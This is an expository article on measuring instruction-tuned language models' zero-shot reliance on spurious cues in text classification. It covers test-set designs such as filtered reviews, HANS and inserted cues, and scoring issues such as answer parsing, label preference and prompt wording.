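# Zero-Shot Baselines for Classification with Spurious Cues in Instruction-Tuned Language Models

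## What a zero-shot baseline for a spurious cue measures

Text classification is the task of assigning a text one label from a fixed set, such as a sentiment score for a restaurant review. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, now do much of this work, but they can choose the right label for the wrong reason. In many collections of labelled texts, some feature correlates with a label without determining it. A model that relies on this feature, called a spurious cue, will score well on the collection and poorly on texts where the correlation doesn't hold. A zero-shot baseline measures what a model does on such a task when given only a written instruction, before anyone has trained it on the task.

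*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers wrote new versions of the reviews, each changing one aspect of the meal (the food, service, ambiance or noise). Five people then rated each text from one to five stars. A toy review in the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", has four stars. It mentions ambiance, through the decor, and is positive overall.

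*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how to keep models from picking up unwanted habits in training. For one dataset, the researchers filtered the CEBaB reviews so that those that mention ambiance are always positive, scoring 3 or 4 on a scale of 0 to 4, and all others score 0, 1 or 2.

In that dataset the mention of ambiance is a cue, a feature of the input that correlates with a label in some dataset but does not determine it. The statistical link between cue and label is a spurious correlation. Many researchers call the cue a shortcut or a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists further names for the habit of relying on a cue, including the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to solve simple problems but was picking up involuntary signals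 from its handler.

The cue is whether a review mentions ambiance, not what the customer thought of it. Someone who hated the decor has a reason to take off a star, so a model that lowers its score for lousy decor is reading the review properly. Two rewritten versions of the lobster review show the difference. One describes lousy decor and the other doesn't mention decor, so only the first contains the cue, but both have three stars.

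Wichers and colleagues gave their reviews to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Meta first trained the model on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then trained it further to follow instructions in ordinary language (instruction tuning). Wei, Bosma and colleagues described an early version of instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, such as a request to say whether a film review is positive or negative, and trained a pretrained model on them.

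A zero-shot test gives such a model an instruction and the input, with no worked examples in the prompt and no training on the task. For the restaurant reviews, the prompt contains the scoring scale of 0 to 4, an instruction to answer with only a number, the review, and a list of the aspects the review mentions. One customer in the data complains about inattentive service and disgusting sushi. The list for that review is "food, service", and the correct answer is 0. When a review mentions the decor, the list includes the word "ambiance", so the cue is explicit in the prompt.

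Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its answers come closer to the labels on examples of one task. Here, the examples are reviews labelled with their scores. The baseline is the zero-shot result of the starting model, which is the model before fine-tuning.

Testing whether a model uses the cue requires two sets of reviews. The cue points to the correct label in the aligned set and to a wrong one in the reversed set. The four-star review with the excellent decor belongs in the aligned set. The version with lousy decor belongs in the reversed set because it mentions ambiance without being positive, and so does a review that raves about the food but doesn't mention ambiance. A model that classifies reviews by their content should do about equally well on both sets, if they are equally hard. A model that relies on the mention of ambiance will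 do well on the aligned set and badly on the reversed set.

### Why "spurious" needs a dataset

Nothing about ambiance is spurious in itself. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation by reference to the training data: an attribute *a* and a label *y* form such a pair when

P_train(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P_train(Y = y),

that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label in that data. If half of all the training reviews are positive but every review that mentions ambiance is, the mention raises the probability from 0.5 to 1. In another collection, where customers bring up the room mainly to complain about it, the same mention would lower the probability. In a third it might make no difference, and then there would be no correlation to exploit.

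The formula alone is too broad, because "excellent" also changes the probability of a positive label. A simple classifier of film reviews in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) gave large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", which seem legitimate, but also to "animated" and "spielberg", which do not. The probabilities are not enough to separate these two kinds of word, so someone has to judge which features bear on the label, and researchers have not agreed on how to do this. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) found "spurious correlation" used for links that exist for no apparent reason, for links that fail to carry over to new contexts, and, in the strictest usage, for every link between a single word and a label. The argument for the strictest usage is that some context can always reverse what a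 word indicates, as when a customer uses "amazing" sarcastically.

The mention of ambiance is an easy case, but negation is harder. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts the word "Titanic" in a film review with the word "not". "Titanic" can correlate with one sentiment because of how the reviews were collected, but it doesn't affect the sentiment of any review. "Not" does affect the sentiment, and human readers need it too, although it can't determine the sentiment without the words around it. A model that ignored negation would rely on one less cue but do worse at the task.

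For experiments, the most workable account asks only that the link between cue and label be able to shift. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, assume that training and test data differ in how often the cue appears with each label and in nothing else. They also assume that, once the label is fixed, the cue is unrelated to the rest of the relevant content. For a task with two labels, a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly then gives a text with cue value *s* these log-odds of being positive:

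log-odds from the content alone + log [ P_train(s | positive) / P_train(s | negative) ].

Suppose 95 percent of the positive training reviews mention ambiance and 5 percent of the negative ones do. A mention then multiplies the odds of "positive" by 95/5, or 19. If a review's content alone would justify a 20 percent chance of being positive, a mention of ambiance raises that to 83 percent. Real models are not perfect learners, but the formula explains why fine-tuning so readily teaches the cue, since following it gives the best predictions on the training data. In the filtered restaurant reviews, the mention of ambiance alone separates high scores from low ones, and a model needs the content only to tell a 3 from a 4, or a 0 from a 2.

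A model can learn to use a cue that correlates with a label in its training data, but it does not necessarily do so. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the word "never" correlates with the label "contradiction" in a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, and that this alone does not show whether a model trained on the dataset uses the word.

The training ratio in the formula is unknown for a zero-shot model. Llama 3 has not been trained on the filtered reviews, so if it scores reviews too high whenever they mention decor, the filtering cannot be the reason. "Spurious" then describes how the cue relates to the labels in the experimenter's dataset, not why the model relies on it.

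A model's zero-shot reliance on a spurious cue may come from its earlier training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) listed avoiding spurious correlations as an advantage of zero-shot use, "unless they occur very broadly" in the pretraining data. For example, people across the web who write about a restaurant's atmosphere may well tend to have enjoyed the evening. The reliance could also come from instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues counted a task as unseen only if they had tuned on no dataset of the same type. Sentiment analysis was one of their tuning tasks, so their model would have counted as zero-shot on restaurant reviews only if they had held out all the sentiment datasets. Developers seldom publish everything that goes into a current model, so for most current models "zero-shot" means only that the experimenter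 gave no examples, and the model may still have seen similar tasks in training.

The instruction can also cause the model to rely on the cue. Wichers and colleagues tried prompts that told the starting model that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others, and measured how far each wording pushed it towards the cue. Worked examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that predictions were more skewed when most of the examples that mentioned a topic had the same label. Leaving out examples removes this source of reliance, which is a good reason to measure the baseline zero-shot.

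### What the baseline is for

The simplest use of a zero-shot baseline is to describe a model's default behaviour. For example, a restaurant chain that asks a chatbot to score reviews needs to know whether mentions of the decor raise the scores. Measuring this involves no fine-tuning, and the result applies to that model with that instruction.

In a fine-tuning experiment, the zero-shot baseline is the model's performance before training. Wichers and colleagues report results for the starting model alongside those for the same model trained on the biased reviews and a version trained on reviews without the correlation. Without the starting model's results, readers may attribute a poor result on the reversed set to the biased data even if the model did just as poorly before training. Matton and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on the same reversed examples with and without fine-tuning.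 In one task, the models judged solutions to mathematics problems, with a user's opinion of the solution added as the cue. The starting models already ranked wrong solutions above right ones most of the time, so without the baseline, readers would have blamed biased fine-tuning for behavior that was largely there before.

The baseline also helps people decide whether to write a prompt or train a classifier. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a question with fixed answer options and returns a probability for each. With a zero-shot prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, mostly those with self-explanatory label names. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) treats the choice as a question of how many labelled examples a trained classifier needs to overtake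 the zero-shot model.

Prompting does well on sentiment. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most zero-shot models equalled or beat a fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, but the fine-tuned classifier beat most of them on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Zero-shot models do worst on categories that depend on a coder's habits. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), the zero-shot models sorted attacks by type and failed almost completely on the category "Unknown", because the prompt could not convey what the coders meant by it.

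A coder's unstated convention and a spurious cue are both regularities of one dataset, and a model fine-tuned on its labelled examples can learn both. When the test set comes from the same source as the training set, learning them raises the fine-tuned classifier's score, so its lead over the zero-shot model overstates how much better it would do on next year's reviews.

### From fine-tuned classifiers to prompted models

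Before 2020, researchers were concerned with fine-tuned classifiers that scored well for the wrong reasons. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another. They built a test set called HANS, which showed that trained models predicted entailment when the two sentences merely shared their words. They considered whether the models' architecture or the training set was at fault, and attributed much of the problem to the training set. They couldn't measure how the strongest of their models, BERT, did on the task before fine-tuning, because it could not output the labels until then. GPT-3 could attempt a task from an instruction alone. In the paper introducing it, Brown and colleagues warned that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows as models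 become more expressive and training data narrower. Instruction tuning followed in 2021 and improved zero-shot answers on many tasks. By 2022, Schwartz and Stanovsky were urging the field to move from large-scale fine-tuning towards zero-shot and few-shot use, because they doubted that any amount of balancing could rid a dataset of its spurious correlations. The survey by Du and colleagues still dealt mainly with fine-tuned models of under a billion parameters and covered prompting briefly near the end. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) are still looking for training methods that stop text classifiers from exploiting shortcuts such as dialect markers.

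### Ability and reliance

The baseline needs separate accuracy figures for aligned and reversed examples, because a single figure can hide a model's dependence on the cue. Two models could each get 55 percent of the restaurant reviews right on a test that is half aligned and half reversed. If one gets 55 percent on each half, it is mediocre at classifying sentiment, and the mention of ambiance makes no difference to its accuracy. If the other gets 90 percent on the aligned half and 20 percent on the reversed half, its accuracy depends heavily on whether the cue points to the correct label.

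Performance on the reversed set alone would not show whether a model relies on the cue either. With five possible scores, blind guessing would also get 20 percent, and a model may be close to guessing for reasons unrelated to ambiance. Brown and colleagues note that an instruction without examples can leave even a person unsure what format the answer should take. Wichers and colleagues subtract performance on the reversed set from performance on the aligned set to separate the cue's effect from skill at the task. A zero-shot baseline has to measure separately whether the model can score a review's sentiment from an instruction alone and whether its score changes because the review mentions the decor.

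## How test sets separate the cue from the label

To find out whether a model classifies a text by its content or by a cue, researchers need test items in which the two lead to different answers. Ordinary test data contain few such items because the cue and the label usually agree. Researchers can select them from existing texts, write new ones, insert a cue into finished texts, or sort a dataset into groups and examine the rare groups. With each method, something besides the cue can also affect accuracy.

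### Filtering reviews in two directions

The restaurant-review test uses a filtering method from Zhou and colleagues, who count scores of 3 and 4 as positive and lower scores as negative. For a topic such as food, they keep only the reviews from the class that is more common when that topic comes up. Wichers and colleagues used this method to pair ambiance with high scores and reversed the pairing for testing.

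A model that does worse on the reversed reviews may be relying on the cue. CEBaB has plenty of texts for this comparison. Its annotators found positive remarks about ambiance in 2,928 texts, negative remarks in 2,597 and none in 5,121.

For a model with no training on the filtered reviews, the comparison shows whether its scores already depend on the mention. However, a mention always comes with an opinion. Abraham and colleagues used their edited reviews to measure how much each aspect matters to human raters. Deleting praise of the ambiance lowered the overall rating by 0.50 stars on average, and deleting a complaint about it raised the rating by 0.91. When a review complains about the decor, the cue and the complaint therefore affect the score in opposite directions, and the test measures only their net effect.

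The filter can also be milder. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), mentions of food in *CEBaB* reviews have a correlation of 0.72 with the outcome, so some reviews still don't fit the pattern. This affects a model trained on the reviews, but not a zero-shot model, which is given only the test items.

### Writing counterexamples

HANS, the test set for natural language inference by McCoy and colleagues, targets three rules of thumb that a model might use instead of working out what the sentences mean:

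- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. It fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. It fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

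For each rule, the researchers wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it doesn't. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of the thirty templates, choosing nouns and verbs that combine plausibly so that a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", since it was often unclear which applied.

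Researchers had to write the counterexamples because ordinary data contains few of them. In MultiNLI, a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it.

PAWS tests paraphrase detection in the way HANS tests entailment. Its makers swapped words, translated sentences into another language and back, and checked the results by hand (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022, *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*). "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are not paraphrases, but they use the same six words. Bandel and colleagues measure overlap as the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. The overlap between these two questions is 6/6, or 1.

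A model that relied entirely on overlap would get every entailment pair in HANS right and every other pair wrong. So would a model that answered "entailment" to everything. This tendency to favour one answer whatever the input, called a label preference, is hard to rule out with HANS alone because all its pairs have complete overlap. McCoy and colleagues had other evidence, since their trained models did well on MultiNLI, which contains all three labels. Checking a zero-shot model for label preference requires running the same prompt on pairs with little overlap. If the model answers "entailment" just as often on those pairs, overlap doesn't explain its answers.

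### Inserting a cue

Researchers can add a cue to existing pairs instead of writing new ones. In an early example, Naik and colleagues (2018) appended "and true is true" to hypotheses from MultiNLI. This lowers the word overlap between premise and hypothesis without changing the correct label. Because "true is true" can't be false, a premise entails or contradicts the longer hypothesis only if it entails or contradicts the original.

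Adding a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis introduces a negation word without changing the correct label. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and it also entails "The actor paid the doctor and green is not red". In MultiNLI, "not" is associated with the contradiction label. If a zero-shot model would give the same answer to a repeated prompt but switches from "entailment" to "contradiction" when the phrase is added, the phrase caused the switch, because the rest of the prompt is the same. Filtering and HANS give less direct evidence that a cue changed the answer.

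The switch could have been caused by the negation in the added phrase or by the lower word overlap between hypothesis and premise. Before the addition, all four distinct words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, and afterwards only four of nine do. A second run with "and true is true" helps separate the two causes, since that phrase also lowers the overlap but contains no negation. If both phrases change the answer equally often, negation is probably not the cause.

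Other inserted cues have no meaning. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024), 90 percent of the negative training sentences end in "xxxx" and 10 percent in "yyyy", and the proportions are reversed for positive sentences. A zero-shot model has no obvious reason to associate either suffix with sentiment, so its accuracy should be about the same on both sets. A difference that appears after fine-tuning very likely comes from the training.

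Meaningful cues are better for studying a model's defaults. Grunenwald and colleagues used ActorCorr, a set of film reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name is paired with positive sentiment and Adam Sandler's with negative sentiment. A model may already associate these names with good or bad films. Each test review comes in three versions: one without an inserted name, one with the name that matches the label and one with the other name. Comparison with the unaltered version shows whether a cue helps as well as hurts. A standard classifier trained on the biased reviews got 75.9 percent right without an inserted name, 87.0 percent with the matching name and 57.4 percent with the other name.

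### How the cue came to go with the label

Two datasets can have equally strong correlations that arose in different ways. Grunenwald and colleagues built three kinds of dataset to test invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to keep only the patterns that predict the label equally well across several training sets.

In one kind of dataset, the label determines which cue is inserted. For example, researchers used a task in which the model classifies Amazon book reviews as helpful or unhelpful. They assigned the word "moon" to one class and "sun" to the other, then inserted one of these words before every common function word, such as "the" or "of". The inserted word matched the label 70 percent of the time in one training set, 90 percent in another, and never in the test set.

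In confounding, a hidden variable influences both the cue and the label. The researchers gave each example a hidden class, which they drew at random for half of the data and set to the true label for the rest. When the hidden class differed from the true label, they used the hidden class as the training label 80 percent of the time. With two classes, the hidden class and the true label differ in a quarter of the examples, so a fifth of all training labels are wrong. In training, the inserted word indicates the hidden class with an error rate of 1 or 10 percent. In the test set, the word always indicates the wrong hidden class, and the researchers score answers against the true labels.

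Selection bias requires no change to the text. The researchers mostly kept book reviews that were either helpful with a high star rating or unhelpful with a low one, and tested on the others. The ambiance filter is also a form of selection.

A zero-shot model processes one text at a time, so the origin of the correlation can't affect its answer to a given text, but it does affect how to interpret the baseline. A model that classified every review correctly would score only 80 percent if it were evaluated against the altered labels in the confounding data. When the correlation comes from selecting texts, the cue is a real property of the text, and the model may already associate it with a label, for example if it tends to label critical reviews unhelpful. Grunenwald and colleagues regard their inserted words as stand-ins for real shortcuts, such as differences in style, which are more diffuse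 and harder to isolate.

### Sorting existing data into groups

Researchers can also leave a dataset as it is and compare groups of examples within it. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) did this with MultiNLI and with FEVER, a dataset of claims that evidence supports, refutes or leaves undecided. They listed 17 negation words, including "not", "never", "failed" and "only". Splitting each of the three labels by whether such a word is present gives six groups.

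In FEVER's training data, the evidence refutes 86.3 percent of the claims that contain a negation word and supports only 7.7 percent. "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage" is one of the supported claims. A model that treats negation as a sign of falsehood will fail on this group, but its average accuracy over the whole test set will barely drop. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. Chen and colleagues trained a standard classifier on FEVER that had an average accuracy of 87.8 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 48.6 percent.

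Groups can also depend on whom a text is about. CivilComments contains online comments labeled for toxicity, and researchers group them by this label and by whether they mention an identity, such as a religion or race. A polite comment by someone who mentions being Muslim belongs to the non-toxic group with an identity term. If a model calls such comments toxic more often than other polite comments, it may be relying on the identity term. Grunenwald and colleagues used a similar dataset, Bias in Bios, which has 397,000 biographies annotated for profession and gender. They resampled it so that every test biography described someone of the minority gender in their profession.

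These texts are natural, and the groups are relevant to how people would use a classifier, but the rare groups can be very small. Supported claims with a negation word make up 0.5 percent of FEVER's 11,710 test examples, or about 59 claims. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is about 6.5 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two prompts could easily be due to chance.

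### Irrelevant and necessary features

A good reader can ignore some cues but needs others. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He express this difference with two probabilities. For a feature with value *x* in a text with label *y*, the probability of necessity is

PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y, context ),

the chance that the label would change if something else took the feature's place. Y(·) stands for the label that the text would have after the change. The probability of sufficiency is

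PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y, context ),

the chance that putting the feature into a text with another label would produce the label *y*. To describe a feature in general, they average over contexts. They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. An irrelevant feature, such as a director's name in a film review, scores low on both. Negation and word overlap have high necessity but low sufficiency.

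Word overlap can be necessary for an entailment label, as the earlier example of the doctor and the actor shows. Changing the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" to "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" or "The actor paid the guard" lowers the overlap, and the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. Changing it to "An actor paid the doctor" also lowers the overlap, but the premise still entails the hypothesis. If these were the only four possible replacements and all were equally likely, the probability of necessity would be 3/4.

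Researchers can test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature by changing that feature and checking whether the answer stays the same. If a zero-shot model scores a film review differently when only the director's name changes, it is relying on the name. This test doesn't work for a feature that affects the correct label, such as "not" in a hypothesis, because a good model should usually change its answer when the word is deleted. To test reliance on such a feature, researchers have to keep it and change the words around it until the correct label changes. The model's accuracy then also depends on whether it interprets those other words correctly.

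Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model from 2019, on MultiNLI and tested it on two sets of non-entailment pairs with high overlap. One set came from HANS, and the other consisted of MultiNLI pairs with more than 80 percent of the hypothesis words in the premise. The model got 56.2 percent right on the HANS pairs and 93.6 percent on the MultiNLI pairs. For BERT, the figures were 12.9 and 82.5 percent. HANS requires understanding passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score on it may reflect hard grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

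Accuracy on HANS also depends on the choice of items and on training. McCoy and colleagues' BERT model got 39 percent right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none right on pairs that only swap subject and object. In both cases, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, so overlap can't explain the difference. With RoBERTa-large, Bandel and colleagues got 81.4 percent on the lexical-overlap counterexamples in HANS after one pass through the training data, and 92.4 percent after six.

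RoBERTa's higher score on MultiNLI, 93.6 percent, may overstate how well it handles high overlap. Of the 261 training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". If the test pairs are similar, the model could get many of them right by using the negation as a cue.

Difficulty alone doesn't fully explain the models' low score on HANS. Crowdworkers got 76 percent right on a sample of HANS, compared with 92 percent for crowdworkers on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But they did about equally well on entailment (75 percent) and non-entailment (77 percent), whereas the models' errors were nearly all on non-entailment. Perhaps a model relies on overlap when it can't interpret a sentence, in which case difficulty and reliance on overlap both contribute to the low score. Testing a zero-shot model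 on the same constructions in pairs with little overlap would help separate the two effects.

### Wording, label errors and label mix

Filtering and grouping keep the wording natural, but they don't make the texts equally difficult. Joshi and colleagues point out that pairs with high and low overlap can require different knowledge. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires knowing that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms. Inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires knowing that northern Canada is cold. A model could do worse on the second pair without using overlap as a shortcut.

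HANS and inserted cues give researchers more control, but the wording is odd. Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran" or put "moon" before every "the". A zero-shot model may do worse on such sentences because they are strange, or because it treats the inserted text as part of the instruction. Researchers can test how much of the effect is due to strangeness by inserting an equally strange phrase that doesn't contain the cue.

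Wrong labels are a particular problem for small groups. Chen and colleagues checked 100 FEVER examples that a statistical test had flagged as outliers and found 24 annotation errors, compared with one in 100 other examples. One claim dates the single "Nice & Slow" to 1968 and is labeled "supports", although the evidence gives the date as 1998. FEVER's training data contain 14,275 refuted claims with a negation word and only 1,267 supported ones. If annotators had wrongly labeled 143 claims in the supported group, a number equal to just 1 percent of the refuted group, the errors would make up 11 percent of the supported group. A model that judged those claims correctly would be marked wrong and would seem to rely on negation.

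Such errors are less likely in HANS because the template determines the label. In CEBaB, at least three of the five raters agreed on the overall score for 88 percent of the texts. Abraham and colleagues put the texts without a majority into the training data, along with all other versions of the same reviews, so every test review has a majority score.

A difference in the mix of labels between the two sets can also create an accuracy gap. Suppose a model gives every review a 4, and 40 percent of the aligned reviews but 20 percent of the reversed ones have that score. The model will seem to rely on ambiance even though it ignores the text. Wichers and colleagues avoid this by computing accuracy separately for each score and averaging, which gives this model 20 percent on both sets. Zhou and colleagues instead discard test examples until the labels are balanced. Neither remedy works for the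 overlap tests in HANS and PAWS, because all the aligned pairs have one label and all the reversed pairs have the other.

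## From the prompt to a measure of reliance

An instruction-tuned model produces text, so researchers have to decide which label the text stands for before they can compute accuracy. A fine-tuned classifier does not require this step because it has one output for each label.

The version of the lobster review with the lousy decor belongs in the reversed set. In the format that Wichers and colleagues used, its prompt would include the list "food, ambiance, service". The review's three stars correspond to a 2 on the prompt's scale of 0 to 4, so a model that judges the content should answer 2. A model that relies on the mention of ambiance may answer 3 or 4.

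The list of allowed labels is easy to leave out of a prompt, but results are much worse without it. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten minimal prompts, which contain little besides the text, with ten that state the task and list the labels. In both cases, the predicted label was found by searching the generated text. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 14.2 percent accuracy with the minimal prompts and 91.3 percent with the full ones. With minimal prompts, models often continued describing the film instead of classifying the review. Many earlier studies of prompt sensitivity used minimal prompts, so their figures may overstate how sensitive a baseline with a proper instruction is to wording.

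### Reading the answer

One way to read an answer is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the allowed labels as the next token (a word or piece of a word). If C is the instruction and x the review, the prediction is the allowed label y with the highest p(y | x, C). This takes one pass through the model and always yields a label, even when the model would probably have written something else. Suppose "3" has a probability of 0.0009, "2" has 0.0001, the other scores have practically none, and nearly all the rest belongs to words like "This" and "Sure". The method returns 3, and if the researcher also rescales the label probabilities to add up to 1, the model seems 90 percent sure. *The Silent Vote* (2026) identifies this rescaling as a significant cause of overconfidence in zero-shot classification.

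Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most likely first token with the answer the model then wrote. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed on as many as 66.2 percent of opinion-survey questions. For the 70B model, the largest in the Llama 2 family, the mismatch was as low as 13.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 7B model scored 41.0 percent by its written answers and 34.9 percent by its first tokens. When the prompt included a sample of the answer format ending in "C", the first-token method chose C about 85 percent of the time for the 70B model, while the written answers were more evenly spread. A baseline prompt that illustrates its format with "Answer: 4" could similarly bias first-token predictions toward 4.

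The alternative is to let the model write freely and then search the text for a label. Pecher and colleagues assigned a label only if exactly one allowed label appeared. Under that rule, "I'd give this a 2" counts as a 2, but "2 out of 4" contains two allowed scores and gets no label.

Reasoning models write out long deliberations before they answer, which makes the answer harder for a program to find. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using several rules for finding the answer. Its accuracy was 15.3 percent when the program accepted only phrases such as "The answer is", and 66.8 percent when it took the last capital letter standing alone. Accuracy rose to 77.0 percent when the researchers gave the model its own reasoning back and asked for the answer again. They counted an answer as wrong whenever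 the program couldn't find it, so accepting only set phrases greatly understated the model's ability.

A second language model can also read the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this with 12 prompt templates on multiple-choice science questions. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 when they compared option probabilities and 0.005 when a judge model read the written answers. But judges also make mistakes, and in a test by Jo and colleagues, Qwen3-32B kept rejecting correct answers. In classification, the judge only has to report which label an answer gives, so it is safer not to show it the correct label.

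Some answers contain no label. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios. Refusals can distort a measure of reliance if they are concentrated in one group. Suppose a model would label 80 percent of comments correctly in every group if it answered them all, but it refuses 30 percent of the toxic comments that mention a religion. If the refused comments are as hard as the others, counting refusals as errors lowers accuracy in that group to 56 percent, and leaving them out restores it to 80 percent. If the refused comments are harder, leaving them out overstates accuracy. Researchers should therefore report the number of unreadable answers for each group as well as the total.

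### Label words and label preference

Even a model that answers in the right format may favour one label because of the word that stands for it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different words for the same thing compete for probability. "Computer" loses some probability to "PC", and in sentiment classification "positive" may lose some to "good" and "favourable". If "negative" has fewer competing synonyms, it has an advantage before the model reads the review. To correct for this, they adjust each option's score for how likely the option already was in the context of the task.

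Label length can have a similar effect, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes for labels with several tokens. The digits 0 to 4 avoid most of that problem, though one digit may still be more likely than another.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, changed only the label words in a sentiment task where half the test sentences were positive. With eight labelled examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the positive label to 91 percent of the test sentences when the labels were "positive" and "negative", 99 percent when they were "kind" and "cruel", and 59 percent when they were "strong" and "weak". Some of this preference exists without examples. Given "circle" and "square" as labels and no examples, all five of their models favoured "circle", with average probabilities of 0.70 to 0.83. A model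 that gives every input the same label scores about 50 percent on a balanced two-label test, the same as random guessing.

More recent models have label preferences too. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether contract clauses contained a certain kind of covenant, which about half of them did. Under a standard prompt with worked examples, it answered "yes" to 98.7 percent of the clauses and was 53.9 percent accurate. Under a zero-shot prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5 percent and was 92.9 percent accurate. The prompt format caused the preference, and a researcher who tried only the first prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

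Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured label preference in ten models on 279 tasks in *Beyond Performance*. One measure is the standard deviation of the accuracies on the individual labels, divided by overall accuracy. If a model gets 90 percent right on one label and 50 percent on the other, and the labels are equally common, the result is 20/70, or 0.29. The Llama 2 models averaged 0.6 or more with zero or two examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning lowered this figure but often moved the average label probabilities further from an even split, so it did not remove the preference.

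### The wording of the instruction

Instruction tuning should make a model robust to how a request is phrased. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested this by comparing instructions used in tuning with 319 new ones written by 36 graduate students in natural language processing. Overall accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points lower with the new instructions across five models, with the largest drops in classification. Alpaca 7B's accuracy on multiclass tasks fell from 32.1 to 16.4 percent. Flan-T5 11B lost only 2.8 points on the same tasks, but the standard deviation across instructions rose from 0.5 to 5.5 points.

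On seven datasets, Flan-T5 11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar instruction. This suggests that "zero-shot" scores from that period partly measured how closely the researcher's phrasing resembled the tuning data.

Current models are steadier, but the wording of a prompt still affects their labels. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, asked Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 to decide whether texts were instances of six concepts, including hate speech and terrorism. Rewording a definition without changing its rule altered between 1.4 and 22.2 percent of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Switching to a competing definition altered 2.9 to 61.0 percent, and always more than rewording did. The models were therefore responding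 to the content of the definitions, but 22.2 percent is a large change for a paraphrase to cause.

The numbering of a scale also affects the ratings a model gives. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, then reversed the scale so that 1 meant very positive. After they converted the answers back, 8.5 percent of GPT-5.4's ratings and 19.5 percent of Llama 4 Maverick's had changed. These prompts contained 25 labelled examples, so zero-shot figures may differ. When the researchers ran identical prompts twice with some randomness in the output, up to 16 percent of ratings changed. For four of the ten models, they could not distinguish the effect of reversing the scale from this noise.

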